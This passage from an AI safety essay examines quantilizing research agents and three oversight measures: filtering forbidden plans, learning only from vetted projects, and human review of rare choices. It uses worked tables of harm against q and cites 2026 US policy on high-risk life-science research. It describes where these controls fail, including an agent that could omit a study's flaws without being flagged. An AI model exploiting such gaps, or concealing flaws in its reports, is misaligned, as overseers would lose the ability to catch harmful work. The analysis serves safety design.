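A commenter under the post defends quantilizing for more modest uses, arguing that its purpose is to be safer than other kinds of AI when the training data is safe and the task needs little selection. It was never meant, the commenter says, to make a model of human behaviour safer. Much useful research fits that description of safe data and little selection. Agents can also do ordinary work in large amounts, so a laboratory could competently screen a million materials without any single choice being beyond a human chemist. But as in other long projects, ordinary choices can add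 up to something no person would do.

### Removing forbidden lines of research

Operators could filter the base distribution before the agent ranks anything, removing plans they would never accept. For the five electrolyte plans, they would delete plan E and scale up the other plans' shares slightly. The table also shows what happens if the filter removes only nine in ten versions of E.

| q | Average harm with no filter | Harm with E removed | Harm with nine tenths of E removed |
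|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 109 | 10 | 19.9 |
| 0.001 | 1000 | 10 | 109 |

Only a perfect filter keeps working well as q gets smaller. If a filter catches nine in ten cases, the operators can reduce q by a factor of ten before the chance of choosing E returns to what it was without the filter.

The result also depends on whether operators remove a forbidden plan before or after the agent ranks the plans. Suppose they forbid only plan D (cutting corners) and set q to 0.05. If they remove D first, the agent chooses C (the careful design) 98% of the time and E 2% of the time, with an average harm of 21. If the agent ranks the full list first, its top 5% contains only D and E, so removing D then leaves only E, with a harm of 1000.

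Writing the filter is the hard part. Imperiale and Casadevall say that the label "dual use", for beneficial research that others could misuse, did not clearly identify the work that needed more scrutiny. In July 2026, the White House approved a policy that replaced US rules from 2024 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research.

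A test of consequences can catch dangerous projects that no list mentions. But someone then has to predict which projects are harmful, and quantilizing was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary. A filter works best for a few dangers that people understand well, with the 1/q limit covering the rest. A filter can also remove valuable work, such as research that might have led to a vaccine.

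### Learning only from vetted work

A stricter approach is to build the base distribution from projects that have passed inspection, which could remove much of the visible carelessness. The American drug audits that Fanelli cites found deficiencies and flaws in 10–20% of studies, so inspectors might reject 100 to 200 of every 1,000 projects. People who expect an inspection may also take more care, which would make their projects better examples.

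Choosing experienced researchers would not be enough. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience working with pathogens. Their education and experience did not prevent the accidents, but this does not show that they are less careful than beginners, because experienced people may do more of the dangerous work.

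Vetting also makes the sample smaller. If 800 projects pass inspection, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from the best eight. Even if all 800 were safe, they would provide almost no evidence about events that occur once in 100,000. The sample would probably also contain fewer unusual ideas, particularly if inspectors rejected projects they didn't understand. Vetted work therefore suits routine research with a moderate q, where common mistakes cause most of the harm.

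### Having people review rare choices

Operators could let the agent make common choices alone but require human approval for rare ones. Suppose they require approval for any plan that fewer than 1% of human researchers would choose. Among the five plans, only E is that rare. At q = 0.1, the agent picks E in 1% of projects, so reviewers would see about 100 cases in 10,000 projects. If they stopped 90 of these, the harm from E would fall by 90%.

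Real plans are harder to sort. If each description includes the exact materials, amounts and temperatures, almost every plan is rare and reviewers have to examine nearly all of them. If the description is only "test a new electrolyte", a dangerous plan may look common. The categories need to separate plans by the features that affect safety, and choosing those features requires some idea of what could go wrong.

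The review also has to come before the work starts. The board in the H5N1 dispute saw the papers after the researchers had finished the experiments, when it could advise only on what to publish. The 2026 policy includes independent assessments of riskier projects and a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous ones, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that under the policy a group of agencies will also monitor developments in AI and biology, but that the policy doesn't ban using AI in hazardous biological projects.

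Reviewing rare choices does not catch common bad practices. Half of the Dutch researchers frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice, so an agent that left out a study's flaws would not look unusual. Operators would have to look for these practices separately, for example by auditing a random sample of ordinary projects and requiring agents to report every experiment they run.
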